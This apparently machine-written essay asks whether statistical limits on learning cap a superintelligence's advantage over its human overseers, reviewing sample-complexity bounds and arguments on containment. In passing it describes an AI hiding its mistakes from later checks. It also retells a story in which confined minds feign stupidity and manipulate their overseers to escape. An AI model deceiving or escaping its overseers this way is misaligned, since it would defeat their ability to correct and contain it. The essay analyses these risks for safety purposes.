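# Do information-theoretic limits on learning cap the advantage of a superintelligence over its overseers?

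## The question and the statistics behind it

Information-theoretic limits on learning are theorems about how accurately anyone can answer a question from a given body of data. They come from statistics and from information theory, the mathematical study of how much one quantity reveals about another. They hold for every method of inference, including methods that nobody has invented yet. *An Introduction to Statistical Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning* (Scarlett, 2024) gives the usual form of these results, which is that any algorithm needs at least a certain number of samples to bring the error down to a stated level. A superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains, would still run some algorithm, so the theorems would apply to it as they do to people.

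How much these limits matter depends on how much better a superintelligence can do than its overseers when both have the same data. The overseers are the people who must judge, correct or stop an AI system, using whatever tools they have. If the superintelligence can do only a little better, containment and oversight look easier than many people fear. Containment means limiting what an AI system can see, say or do so that it cannot cause serious harm. Oversight means checking its outputs and conduct well enough to correct them. If the superintelligence can do much better, the theorems are still true, but the overseers can take little comfort from them.

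### Where a learner's error comes from

Suppose a hospital wants to predict from medical records which patients will return within a month. Two patients can have identical records, yet one returns and the other does not, so even the best possible predictor will be wrong about some patients. The irreducible error is the error that the best possible predictor still makes, given what can be observed. A new blood test could lower it by adding to what can be observed, but more thought about the old records could not.

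The hospital also has only so many past patients to learn from, and a pattern in a few thousand records may be an accident. The extra error a learner makes because its data are finite is the estimation error. Finally, the learner may lack the computing power (or the time, or the wits) to find the best rule that the records support, and may settle for a worse one. So

$$\text{error} = \text{irreducible error} + \text{estimation error} + \text{error from limited computing}.$$

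Unlimited computing removes only the last term. The error that remains for the best possible learner is the data limit, which is the lowest error any learner could reach from a given body of data with unlimited computing. It consists of the irreducible error plus whatever estimation error no learner can avoid.

Researchers in the field have long set computation aside at first. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, trace this practice to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and his maxim "information first, then computation". They study what an ideal learner could achieve with no computational constraints. Real learners can fall well short of this, and Scarlett warns that gaps between information-theoretic and computational limits are common.

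### What "lowest possible" means

A useful limit on the "lowest error any learner could reach" has to cover several possible states of the world at once, because for any single state, some method makes no error by luck. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.50 or 0.55, and an observer must say which after watching some flips. An observer who ignores the flips and always answers "0.55" makes no error if that is the coin's true probability.

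One way to do this is to average over them. The weights in the average are the prior: the weight a learner gives to each hypothesis before it sees the data. The alternative is to look at the worst state. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee over a stated class of problems. In symbols, let $\theta$ stand for the unknown truth, $X^n$ for the $n$ observations, $T$ for a method that turns observations into an answer, and $L$ for the loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one in the coin problem. With a prior $\pi$, the lowest average error is

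$$\inf_T \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \pi}\, \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[L(T(X^n), \theta)\big],$$

and the minimax risk, which Oechtering, in *Infotheory for Statistics and Learning*, writes in a slightly more general form, is

$$\inf_T \; \sup_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[L(T(X^n), \theta)\big].$$

Here "sup" gives a method's error under the truth that is hardest for it, and "inf" gives the lowest such error across all methods. A worst case is at least as bad as an average, so the minimax risk is never smaller than the lowest average error, whatever the prior.

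Sample complexity turns the question round. It fixes the accuracy and asks for the data: it is the number of observations needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. In the version that Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, uses, the accuracy is an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ and the confidence is $1-\delta$:

$$n(\varepsilon,\delta) = \min\big\{\,n : \text{some method has } \Pr[\text{error} \le \varepsilon] \ge 1-\delta \text{ for every truth in the class}\,\big\}.$$

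("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". The "probably" is $\delta$ and the "approximately" is $\varepsilon$.)

### Two coins

The coin problem has an exact solution. Suppose the two coins are equally likely beforehand. Any method assigns an answer, "0.50" or "0.55", to each possible sequence of flips. For each sequence, the method errs when the other coin produced it, so the total error is smallest if the method always names the coin more likely to produce that sequence. Statisticians call this rule the likelihood-ratio test, and no method can have a lower total error. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, credit the general result to Neyman and Pearson, who published it in 1933.

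For these two coins, the test is to count heads and compare the count with a cut-off at about 52.5% of the flips. After 100 flips, the observer should answer "0.55" on seeing 53 heads or more. The fair coin gives 50 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so the cut-off is half a standard deviation above the average. About 31% of the area under a normal curve lies beyond that point, so the fair coin is mistaken for the biased one about 31% of the time. The biased coin gives 55 heads on average, with nearly the same spread, and falls short of the cut-off about 31% of the time too. The best possible test is therefore wrong about 31% of the time, compared with 50% for blind guessing.

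After 1,000 flips the averages are 500 and 550 heads, and the standard deviation is a little under 16. The cut-off, at about 525 heads, is now about 1.6 standard deviations from either average, and the error drops to about 6%. No intelligence could improve on either error rate, because it would have the same flips to work from and could do no better than count the heads.

The same arithmetic shows why small differences take so many tosses to detect. If the two probabilities differ by $\Delta$, the distance from each average to the cut-off is about $n\Delta/2$ heads, and the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{n}/2$. Their ratio is $\Delta\sqrt{n}$, and the error depends only on this ratio (to a good approximation, when the coins are nearly fair). If $\Delta$ is halved, $\sqrt{n}$ must double to keep the error the same, so $n$ must quadruple. Mohan (2019), in *Lecture 1*, gives the general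 rule that the number of tosses needed to tell a fair coin from a slightly biased one is on the order of one over the square of the bias.

| Lowest possible error | 100 flips | 400 flips | 1,000 flips | 4,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 against 0.55 | 31% | 16% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 0.50 against 0.525 | 40% | 31% | 21% | 6% |

The prior changes these numbers, sometimes drastically. Suppose the coin comes from a bag in which nine coins out of ten are fair. An observer who ignores the flips and answers "0.50" is already right 90% of the time. After 100 flips, the best test now answers "0.55" only if at least 64 are heads, and its error is just under 10%, so the flips have barely reduced the error. Two observers who watch the same flips can have quite different error rates if only one of them knows about the bag. Comparing observers who have "the same data" therefore means little unless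 the data includes what each knew beforehand.

### Learning a whole class of rules

Most learning problems involve far more than two hypotheses. A learner that sorts X-rays into "fracture" and "no fracture" picks one rule out of an enormous class, and a richer class takes more data to narrow down. The standard measure of richness is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class of yes-or-no rules shatters a set of cases if, for every way of labelling those cases yes or no, some rule in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

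Rules of the form "yes if the temperature is above some cut-off" have VC dimension 1. They can label any single temperature either way, but no such rule can label 10 degrees yes and 20 degrees no. Straight lines that divide a plane into a yes side and a no side have VC dimension 3. Some classes shatter sets of any size, and *VC Theory Overview*, an online introduction to the subject, gives the example of all convex regions. For such a class, no finite amount of data guarantees success in every case.

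When the labels contain no noise and some rule in the class is exactly right, the number of observations that a learner needs is at least of order

$$\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Hanneke gives the known lower bound with its constants. When $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/8 and $\delta$ is at most 1/100, a learner needs at least $(d-1)/(32\varepsilon)$ observations and at least $\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\ln(1/\delta)$. For a class of VC dimension 1,001, an error of 1% and a confidence of 99%, the first expression is 3,125 observations and the second is about 456. Hanneke's own contribution was a learner that needs at most on the order of this many observations, which settled a question that had been open for decades.

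With noisy labels the denominator becomes $\varepsilon^2$:

$$\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ now measures how far the learner's error exceeds that of the best rule in the class. The coins show where the square comes from. Without noise, one counterexample kills a wrong rule, and a rule that errs on 1% of cases will probably meet a counterexample within a few hundred observations. With noise, a single contrary label may be an accident. The learner has to compare error rates, which is the coin problem again, and the price is the square. At an accuracy of 1% the difference is a factor of about a hundred, before constants.

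Even without noise, some classes require the squared amount of data when the labels follow a fixed rule outside the learner's class. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) recounts this earlier result and proves that the lower rate holds for classes in which any two rules disagree on a limited number of cases. The lower rate is multiplied by a factor that grows with that number, and it is achievable because the learner can memorise labels it has seen.

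A single formula now covers the noiseless case, the noisy case and everything between. Let $L^*$ be the error of the best rule in the class. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, state the lower bound: for every learner there is some problem on which, with probability at least $\delta$, its error is at least

$$L^* + c\left(\sqrt{\frac{L^*\,(d+\ln(1/\delta))}{n}} + \frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

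for a fixed constant $c$. If $L^*$ is zero, the square root vanishes and the noiseless rate is left. They also built a learner that matches the bound up to a constant. But the constant in their guarantee is $7 \times 10^8$, so the theorem fixes how the error shrinks as data accumulate and says very little about its actual size on a given task. Nor is $L^*$ quite the irreducible error. It is the best that the chosen class can do, and a learner with a better class in mind could go below it.

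### Why cleverness does not get round the bounds

Proofs of such bounds must cover every possible method, which they do without examining any particular one. Lucien Le Cam's approach, as described in *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026), uses two hypotheses that call for clearly different answers but produce data that look almost the same. Any method that answered well under both could also be used to tell them apart, so if no test can tell them apart, no method can answer well under both.

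How alike the data look has an exact measure, the total variation distance $TV$. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to any one event. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 15* gives the lowest possible error in telling two equally likely hypotheses apart as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - TV).$$

With 100 flips, the event whose probability differs most between the two coins is "53 heads or more". Its probability is about 31% under the fair coin and 69% under the biased one. The distance is therefore about 0.38, and the formula gives the 31% error in the table.

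Robert Fano's inequality deals with many hypotheses at once. Suppose one of $M$ possibilities is true and all are equally likely beforehand, so that picking out the right one takes $\log_2 M$ bits of information. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give the bound, which in bits reads

$$\Pr[\text{wrong}] \ge 1 - \frac{I + 1}{\log_2 M}.$$

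$I$ is the mutual information between the truth and the learner's answer, which is the number of bits the answer reveals about the truth. With 1,024 possibilities, the learner needs 10 bits to identify the right one. If it has only 4, it will be wrong at least half the time.

A further theorem, the data processing inequality, makes this a limit on every learner. An answer computed from data cannot carry more information about the truth than the data carry, though computation can put that information into a usable form or lose some of it. If the observations are independent once the truth is fixed, their total information is at most the sum of what each carries. One flip in the two-coin problem carries about 0.0018 of a bit about which coin is in play, so a hundred flips carry at most 0.18 of a bit, while certainty would take one bit.

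The same argument gives the bound for classes of rules. The proof in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) takes a set of $d+1$ cases that the class shatters. It makes one case very common and spreads a total probability of $4\varepsilon$ evenly over the other $d$. Because the class shatters the set, the rare cases can have any combination of labels, so knowing some labels doesn't help predict the rest. To keep its error below $\varepsilon$, a learner must label about three quarters of the rare cases correctly, which requires roughly $0.19d$ bits. Each observation falls on a rare case with probability $4\varepsilon$, so it provides at most $4\varepsilon$ bits on average. Dividing $0.19d$ by $4\varepsilon$ shows that the learner needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ observations.

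### The bound on the lead

The lead is the overseer's error minus the AI system's error on the same task. Write $E_O$ for the overseer's error, $E_A$ for the AI system's and $D$ for the data limit. No learner gets below the data limit, so $E_A \ge D$, and therefore

$$\text{lead} = E_O - E_A \;\le\; E_O - D.$$

This is one line of algebra, but the rest of the argument depends on it. It requires that both parties work from the same data on the same task, and that all three errors average over the possible truths in the same way. It does not require the exact value of $D$. Any proven floor beneath $D$ also gives a valid cap, though a looser one. (A minimax bound supplies such a floor only for the worst case in its class, which may not be the case at hand.)

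In the coin example, the data limit $D$ is 31% after 100 flips. An overseer who counts all the heads and applies the right cut-off also errs 31% of the time, so no superintelligence can have a lead over them. An overseer who has time to look at only 25 of the flips errs about 40% of the time, so the lead can be up to 9 percentage points. If the record grows to 1,000 flips and the overseer still looks at only 25, the data limit falls to 6% and the possible lead rises to 34 points.

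So the data limit, whether low or high, caps the lead tightly only if the overseer is already close to it. Calculating the cap requires both $E_O$ and $D$, but the theorems are only about $D$. $E_O$ depends on what people and their tools manage in practice, and can be determined only by measurement.

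## The case that the limits lie close to human ability

Several writers believe that people already perform close to the data limit, at least on the tasks that would decide a struggle for control between people and machines. They argue from what inference requires and from how unpredictable the world is, and hardly any of them mention minimax risk. Some of their arguments establish much more than others.

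### Improvement without new data

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a possible "intelligence explosion", in which a system uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, becomes better at the next round of improvement, and soon surpasses everyone else. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) replies that becoming more intelligent in any domain must include becoming better at prediction there, so there will be no explosion if it is hard for a system to improve its own prediction.

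He models the system as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with a prior and updates it on data. For a hypothesis $H$ and data $X$,

$$P(H \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(X)}.$$

Such a reasoner could do better by improving its calculation, its speed, its prior or its data. Benthall asks what makes each of these hard to improve, and uses Bostrom's term "recalcitrance" for a system's resistance to improvement.

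| What could improve | What bounds it | Recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | A perfect update | Infinite at the limit |
| Speed | The hardware | Infinite at the limit |
| Prior | The true prior | Infinite, unalterable |
| Data | No bound | Unknown |

No calculation can be more accurate than an exact one, and no program can run faster than its hardware allows. The prior is by definition whatever the reasoner did not learn from data, so the reasoner has no grounds for changing it and could get a better one only by luck. "Intelligence in prediction is a matter of using data intelligently", he writes. The remaining ways to improve are better data and faster hardware, and a system has to get both from the outside world.

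The growth equation shows why recalcitrance matters. Let $I$ be intelligence, $O$ the effort that goes into raising it and $R$ the recalcitrance. Bostrom's model is

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}.$$

Part of the effort comes from the system itself and part from outside researchers, so $O = \alpha I + \beta$. If $R$ is constant, the rate of growth rises in step with $I$, and $I$ grows exponentially. Benthall lets $R$ rise with $I$ as well:

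$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha_o I + \beta_o}{\alpha_r I + \beta_r}.$$

Once $I$ is large, the two $\beta$ terms hardly matter and the two $I$s cancel. The rate settles at $\alpha_o/\alpha_r$, so growth becomes linear.

Growth depends heavily on whether recalcitrance rises with $I$. Suppose two systems start at $I = 1$ and each puts in an effort of $I + 1$. The first has a constant recalcitrance of 10, and the second has a recalcitrance of $I + 9$, which is also 10 at the start. After 100 units of time, the first system has reached about 44,000 and the second about 72.

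But the result depends on how steeply recalcitrance rises. If it rose only with the square root of $I$, growth would follow the square of time, which is slower than exponential but much faster than linear. Benthall expects recalcitrance to rise because a system would find the easy improvements first. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how steep the rise would be, and he does not call the argument decisive. Linear growth also has no ceiling, so a system would still pass every human level, only later. The equation describes the pace of growth and does not determine how far above people the system could go.

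The row for the prior also has a problem, because thinking can improve a working prior, the one a reasoner actually uses. A perfect Bayesian reasoner has already worked out everything that its hypotheses imply, but no real reasoner has. For example, someone asked whether a certain 50-digit number is prime can reasonably start at about one chance in 115, the share of primes among numbers of that size. A calculation then settles the question without any new observation. Scientists do something similar when they notice that two theories they half believe contradict each other, or when they think of a hypothesis that nobody had written down.

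Benthall could count these gains as accuracy of calculation, since a perfect reasoner would have made them all at the outset. Whether the limits lie close to human ability would then depend on how far people are from perfect calculation. "Infinite at the limit" means that a limit exists, but he doesn't estimate how far away it is. In the terms of the hospital example, accuracy and speed both belong to the error from limited computing, and for human predictors that error could be small or huge.

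As for data, he leaves the difficulty of getting more of it unknown, because it depends on the environment. A system that could gather useful data much faster than its overseers would escape the argument altogether. (He would accordingly direct concern towards policy on data access and storage.)

### Where extra skill stops paying

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including software engineering and hacking. But they doubt that it would have much of an advantage where it matters, in long-range strategy, because the world becomes unpredictable for everybody that far ahead.

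They draw this as a cartoon graph of how much ability (skill, computing and data) it takes to predict an event about as well as anyone could, depending on how far ahead the event lies. Looking further ahead takes more ability at first, and even the best forecasts get worse. Many real systems become unpredictable beyond a finite horizon. There the best forecast is a simple baseline, such as the average temperature for the season, which a modest forecaster can supply as well as a brilliant one. The overseer's error and the data limit then both equal the baseline's error, so the lead is zero. Extra skill helps only on questions that are neither trivial nor unpredictable.

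Barak and Edelman apply this to jobs. A client can judge an engineer's bridge design before anyone builds it, but nobody can judge a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until it has played out. They conclude that an "AI engineer will be much more useful than an AI CEO". Their evidence is scores from Swedish army entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues had tabulated by the men's occupations.

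| Occupation | Score, in standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

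The heads of large companies score lower than doctors but earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman reason that if leadership depended mainly on processing a lot of information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

The table doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the company, as one would expect if ability counted for more in harder jobs. Success in a job that draws on many traits also doesn't require an extreme score on any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that running a company drew equally on twelve independent traits. People three standard deviations above average overall would then average $3/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.87, on each. The large-company executives scored almost exactly that, even though all twelve traits would matter in this example. The Swedish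 records include no one comparable to a machine far above people on all twelve traits at once.

Barak and Edelman make a better argument with a thought experiment about two companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and in the other an AI sets the strategy. An AI adviser has to explain how a decision would improve something people can interpret, for instance that selling a product at a loss would raise market share. The AI executive might follow a plan that has no short explanation, as when a chess program sacrifices its queen after searching a vast tree of possible replies, and the board would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman expect such plans to gain little in an unpredictable world. They therefore think the contest that matters is between AI systems with long-term goals and people helped by AI systems with only short-term goals.

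A superintelligence should be compared with overseers who have tools, since good tools lower their error. Critics objected most strongly to this comparison in the discussion that followed. If people depend on AI to restrain AI, they are only as safe as the AI they rely on. Training for short tasks might also accidentally produce long-term aims. If a developer discovers months later that a system has been hiding its mistakes, and trains it not to, the system may learn to stop hiding them, or it may learn to hide them from the later check as well.

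Barak and Edelman note a precedent from chess that is awkward for their argument. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a program consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, a self-taught program, arrived, presumably because the person would add nothing.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, disputes the graph in its wiki page *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). It argues that the best possible forecast doesn't necessarily take less ability at long range, though the benefit of a little more ability does fall. This is because good rules of thumb for a chaotic system are themselves hard to find. AI Impacts concludes that the gap in skill may be smaller than one would expect, but that the argument doesn't show that it is close to zero.

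A more basic objection is that the weather keeps returning to the same range of states, which makes a seasonal average a good guess, while wealth and technology have grown for centuries without settling into such a range. A planner who cannot foresee the next decade can still use it to acquire money, computing power and knowledge, which help in almost any future. A defender of the graph can rightly answer that a simple trend needs only a simple forecast, which people can make too. But building the next technology also requires solving a long series of engineering problems with quick feedback, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to do very well on those. A long plan can consist largely of such short problems, with the planner observing the world again after each one.

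### Chaos and pinball

The finite horizon in the graph is an assumption for many real systems, but a mathematical fact for some. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially with time. No instrument is perfectly precise, so no one can reliably predict such a system beyond some point. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the weather as the classic example. After about ten days, large simulations of the atmosphere do worse than the historical averages for the same location. Better instruments extend this limit only logarithmically. If errors double every day, halving the initial error extends the forecast by one day.

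In a companion piece, AI Impacts works out the limit for a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks of radius $R$ stand at least a distance $L$ apart on a flat, frictionless board, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible. Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance $db$ as it approaches a disk. Because the disk is round, the ball meets the surface at a slightly different angle, off by $d\theta = db/(R\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the path and a line straight out from the surface. The bounce doubles that difference. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the intended path and the actual one are apart by at least

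$$2L\,d\theta = \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db \;\ge\; \frac{2L}{R}\,db.$$

With $R$ = 2 cm and $L$ = 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. Over 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, grows by a factor of $5^{12}$ to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball aimed at the centre of a disk could miss it entirely. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball much more precisely than to within the size of an atom, so 12 bounces is the limit for any player.

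The same formula shows roughly how near people are to this ceiling. A player who can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre can follow the ball for about three bounces. A million times more precision adds fewer than nine bounces, though that still means the best possible player can follow the ball for about four times as long. The extra bounces come from finer measurement and machining, and thought contributes little because predicting the path takes only school geometry. With the same measurements, a patient person could predict it as well as a superintelligence.

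Chaos rules out one kind of story about how containment fails. In it, a confined AI says something that makes its guard use a slightly different tone with the next person they meet. This starts a long chain of events that ends in disaster, and the AI foresees every step. AI Impacts considers this ridiculous because the chain would pass through an unpredictable system at some point. Heninger and Johnson add that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If this makes some human behaviour inherently unpredictable, people will be harder to manipulate. Heninger and Johnson leave open whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

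Most plans, like good pinball, don't depend on such chains. AI Impacts itself raises the objection, asking how some people get so much better at pinball than others if the ball is so unpredictable. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper, aim, and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, which keeps it out of the part of the table where nobody can predict its path. Similarly, a planner can often choose steps that work however the chaotic parts turn out, and correct course along the way. Engineers can even remove the chaos from some systems. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, swings chaotically, but a fast enough vibration can hold it upright.

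The argument from chaos also applies to people, yet they have gained an overwhelming advantage over every other species. Ruling out a similar advantage for a superintelligence would require showing that people have already found most of the regularities worth finding. Heninger and Johnson do not claim this, and they accept that many tasks leave ample room to exceed human ability. The wiki page illustrates the range with games. Tic-tac-toe leaves no room because people already play it perfectly, and pinball leaves little because nobody can predict the ball's path for long. Chess left plenty of room, and machines have been ahead of people since 1997.

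### Forecasting and persuasion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor claim that people are near the limit on specific tasks. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) treats AI as a tool like electricity or the internet. They point out that modern people owe their power over the world to technology, since human biology has barely changed. They therefore think AI should be compared with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI is the more intelligent of the two.

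They see speed as the main human handicap. Speed is decisive in chess, but few real tasks resemble chess, and where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part. In many other areas, they think the irreducible error is high and "human performance is essentially near that limit".

They predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and especially when they have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

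The second prediction is harder to refute than it looks because it covers only persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an evaluation in which some tests just asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. Others asked them to make a small sacrifice, such as donating a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. An AI could excel at all of these tests without contradicting the prediction.

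This argument comes closer than the others for a limit near human ability to what the bound on the lead requires, because it addresses both the overseer's error and the limit. People who are close to the irreducible error are at least as close to the data limit, so no AI system with the same data could have much of a lead. But the essay presents this as a prediction, based on a general view of human ability, and measures neither the overseer's error nor the limit. Forecasting tournaments and persuasion experiments can provide some measurements.

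It is less clear what would count as a refutation. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they don't know how much allowance to make for "well-known but minor human limitations", such as poor calibration in forecasters and limited patience in persuaders. (Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time.) The allowance could decide the result. A common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance to events that each have a 70% chance of happening, their average score will be 0.25, while the best possible average is 0.21. Overconfidence alone adds nearly a fifth to the unavoidable error, and people could reasonably disagree about whether an AI that avoided it had "meaningfully" outperformed the forecaster. Similarly,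 if an AI persuades more people because it never tires of the conversation, it is unclear whether to discount that advantage, since those people have still been persuaded.

New observations could also lower the irreducible error, as the blood test could in the hospital example. An election that looks like a toss-up from the polls might be much less uncertain to someone who could read every voter's messages. The prediction is most plausible when both sides see the same public information.

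*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, rejects the essay's whole framework and disputes six of its theses. One, in the group's summary, is that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Another is that control is enough to reduce the risk without alignment (giving a system aims that fit those of people). The two predictions could turn out right whichever side is correct about these theses, but they cover only two tasks. An AI that was no better than a trained team at predicting elections might still be far better at finding flaws in the software that confines it.

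### A minimax floor in a model of runaway growth

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, put a minimax bound directly into a model of self-improvement. They ask when a system's capability $I$ could become infinite in a finite time. It does so if

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \ge a\,I^p \quad \text{with } p > 1,$$

and it does not if growth never exceeds a fixed multiple of $I^p$ with $p \le 1$. Benthall's equations fit this scheme. When $I$ is large, constant recalcitrance corresponds to $p = 1$ and exponential growth, and his rising recalcitrance to $p = 0$ and a straight line. In the newer model, algorithms, computing, energy and data all contribute to $p$, and the limits on learning reduce the contribution from data.

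Their measure of capability implies a ceiling. They divide the system's loss on each benchmark task by the task's irreducible error, and capability rises by one unit when the geometric mean of these ratios falls by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. No ratio can fall below 1, so a system whose mean ratio is 2 can gain only $\ln 2$, or about 0.7 of a unit. If the figures for irreducible error are right, capability on this scale can never become infinite, and any growth law with $p > 1$ must break down before that point. The ceiling applies only to losses on those benchmarks, and the model contains no estimate of how far below it people are.

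The minimax bound enters at a separate step. Jafari and colleagues suppose that a learner's excess error $\mathcal{E}$ after $N$ observations has a floor,

$$\mathcal{E}(N) \ge c\,N^{-r},$$

with $c$ positive and $r$ between 0 and 1. They infer that the error cannot fall faster than a certain rate,

$$-\frac{d\mathcal{E}}{dN} \le c'\,N^{-r-1},$$

and hence that each new observation adds less and less to capability.

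This doesn't follow, because a floor limits how low the error can go, and a learner far above the floor can approach it at any speed. Let $c = 1$ and $r = 1/2$. After 10,000 observations, the floor is at 0.01 and falls by about 0.0000005 with each further observation. A learner might have an error of 0.30 at that point, then find a pattern and drop to 0.02 over the next 100 observations. Its error stays above the floor but falls 5,600 times as fast. A larger constant $c'$ would not help, because the drop could be even more sudden.

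The formula for the contribution from data also has a problem. Jafari and colleagues cap this contribution at a multiple of $\beta - r$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the effect of data before the bound applies. A smaller $r$ therefore loosens the cap, even though it also means that the floor sinks more slowly as data accumulate, which they say makes runaway growth less likely. In one version of the formula, the contribution can also turn negative, which would mean that more data made the system worse. A later version stops it at zero.

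Two further assumptions would rescue the step from a floor to a speed limit. The learner's error has to track the floor, staying below $C N^{-r}$ for some constant $C$. And returns have to diminish, so that no observation lowers the error by more than an earlier one did. Then the drop at observation $N$ is at most the average drop over the previous $N/2$ observations, which is at most

$$\frac{\mathcal{E}(N/2)}{N/2} \;\le\; 2^{1+r}\,C\,N^{-r-1}.$$

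This is the speed limit they want, but it holds only for a learner already near the floor. For any other learner, the floor limits only how much error is left to remove. The learner with an error of 0.30 on 10,000 observations could cut that error by up to 0.29 by finding a better method, with no new data. The model has a separate term for better algorithms, which the minimax bound does not restrict. If that learner is the overseer, the floor allows an AI system's error to be at most 0.29 lower than the overseer's.

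## The case that the limits lie far above human ability

Other writers accept all the theorems about the data limit but think people fall far short of it. The best-known statement of this view is a piece of fiction. If the view is right, the overseer's error is much larger than it needs to be, and the cap on a superintelligence's advantage is too high to be reassuring.

### A message in the stars

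*That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. It is set in a world where the average person has an IQ of 140 and people like Einstein are common. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star per second. Each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, which gives observers on Earth one bit. The changes stop after a month and a half, when the observers have 4,194,304 bits.

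The message is highly repetitive. The second group of 32 bits matches the first in all but seven places, and analysts soon work out that the bits form a grid, like a picture. They have ten years to think before the next picture arrives, and by then many physicists believe the grid shows objects in five-dimensional space. The second picture fits their theory and counts against its main rival, the third forces a major revision of their equations of motion, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

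The senders turn out to be slow, not very intelligent beings who run the human universe as a simulation. The humans work out the senders' psychology, pretend to be stupid, talk their way onto the senders' internet and trick someone into mixing the chemicals that build the humans' first machines. This takes half a billion years for the humans but only three days for the senders, who never suspect anything. The humans represent a confined superintelligence, and the senders represent its overseers.

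Yudkowsky's moral is that not even Einstein came anywhere near using sensory data efficiently. He grants that there is a limit, which is that one more bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. This is easy to check. Suppose that hypotheses with a total probability of $p$ predict that the next bit will be 1, and the rest predict 0. A 1 arrives with probability $p$ and rules out $1-p$, while a 0 arrives with probability $1-p$ and rules out $p$. The expected loss is

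$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{2},$$

with equality when $p$ is one half. A single surprising bit can do far more. If $p$ is 0.99 and a 0 arrives, 99% of the probability goes at once, but that happens only one time in a hundred.

He thinks people who hear that something is "bounded" assume the bound must be of a familiar size. He points out that a supernova's power is also bounded, but a fireproof suit would not protect anyone from it.

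This is a good reply to anyone who infers that people must be close to a limit because the limit exists. But it gives no reason to think that the limit is far away, since some bounds are of a familiar size, such as the 12 bounces in simplified pinball. The story isn't evidence that the limit is far away either, because its author chose a message that clever people could decipher. Half a billion years for the humans is also only three days for the senders, so the humans think about 60 billion times as fast, and the ten years between pictures last about five thousandths of a second for the senders. Much of what the humans achieve comes from this extra time, which no limit on data restricts.

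### Thirty observations or three hundred

The halving rule shows how much a learner could gain by using data well. Suppose one of a billion hypotheses is true and all are equally likely beforehand. Identifying the true one takes $\log_2 10^9 \approx 30$ bits. A learner that gets one bit from each observation needs about 30 observations, and one that gets a tenth of a bit needs about 300.

| Observations | Hypotheses left, at 1 bit each | Hypotheses left, at 0.1 bit each |
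|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million | 500 million |
| 30 | 1 | 125 million |
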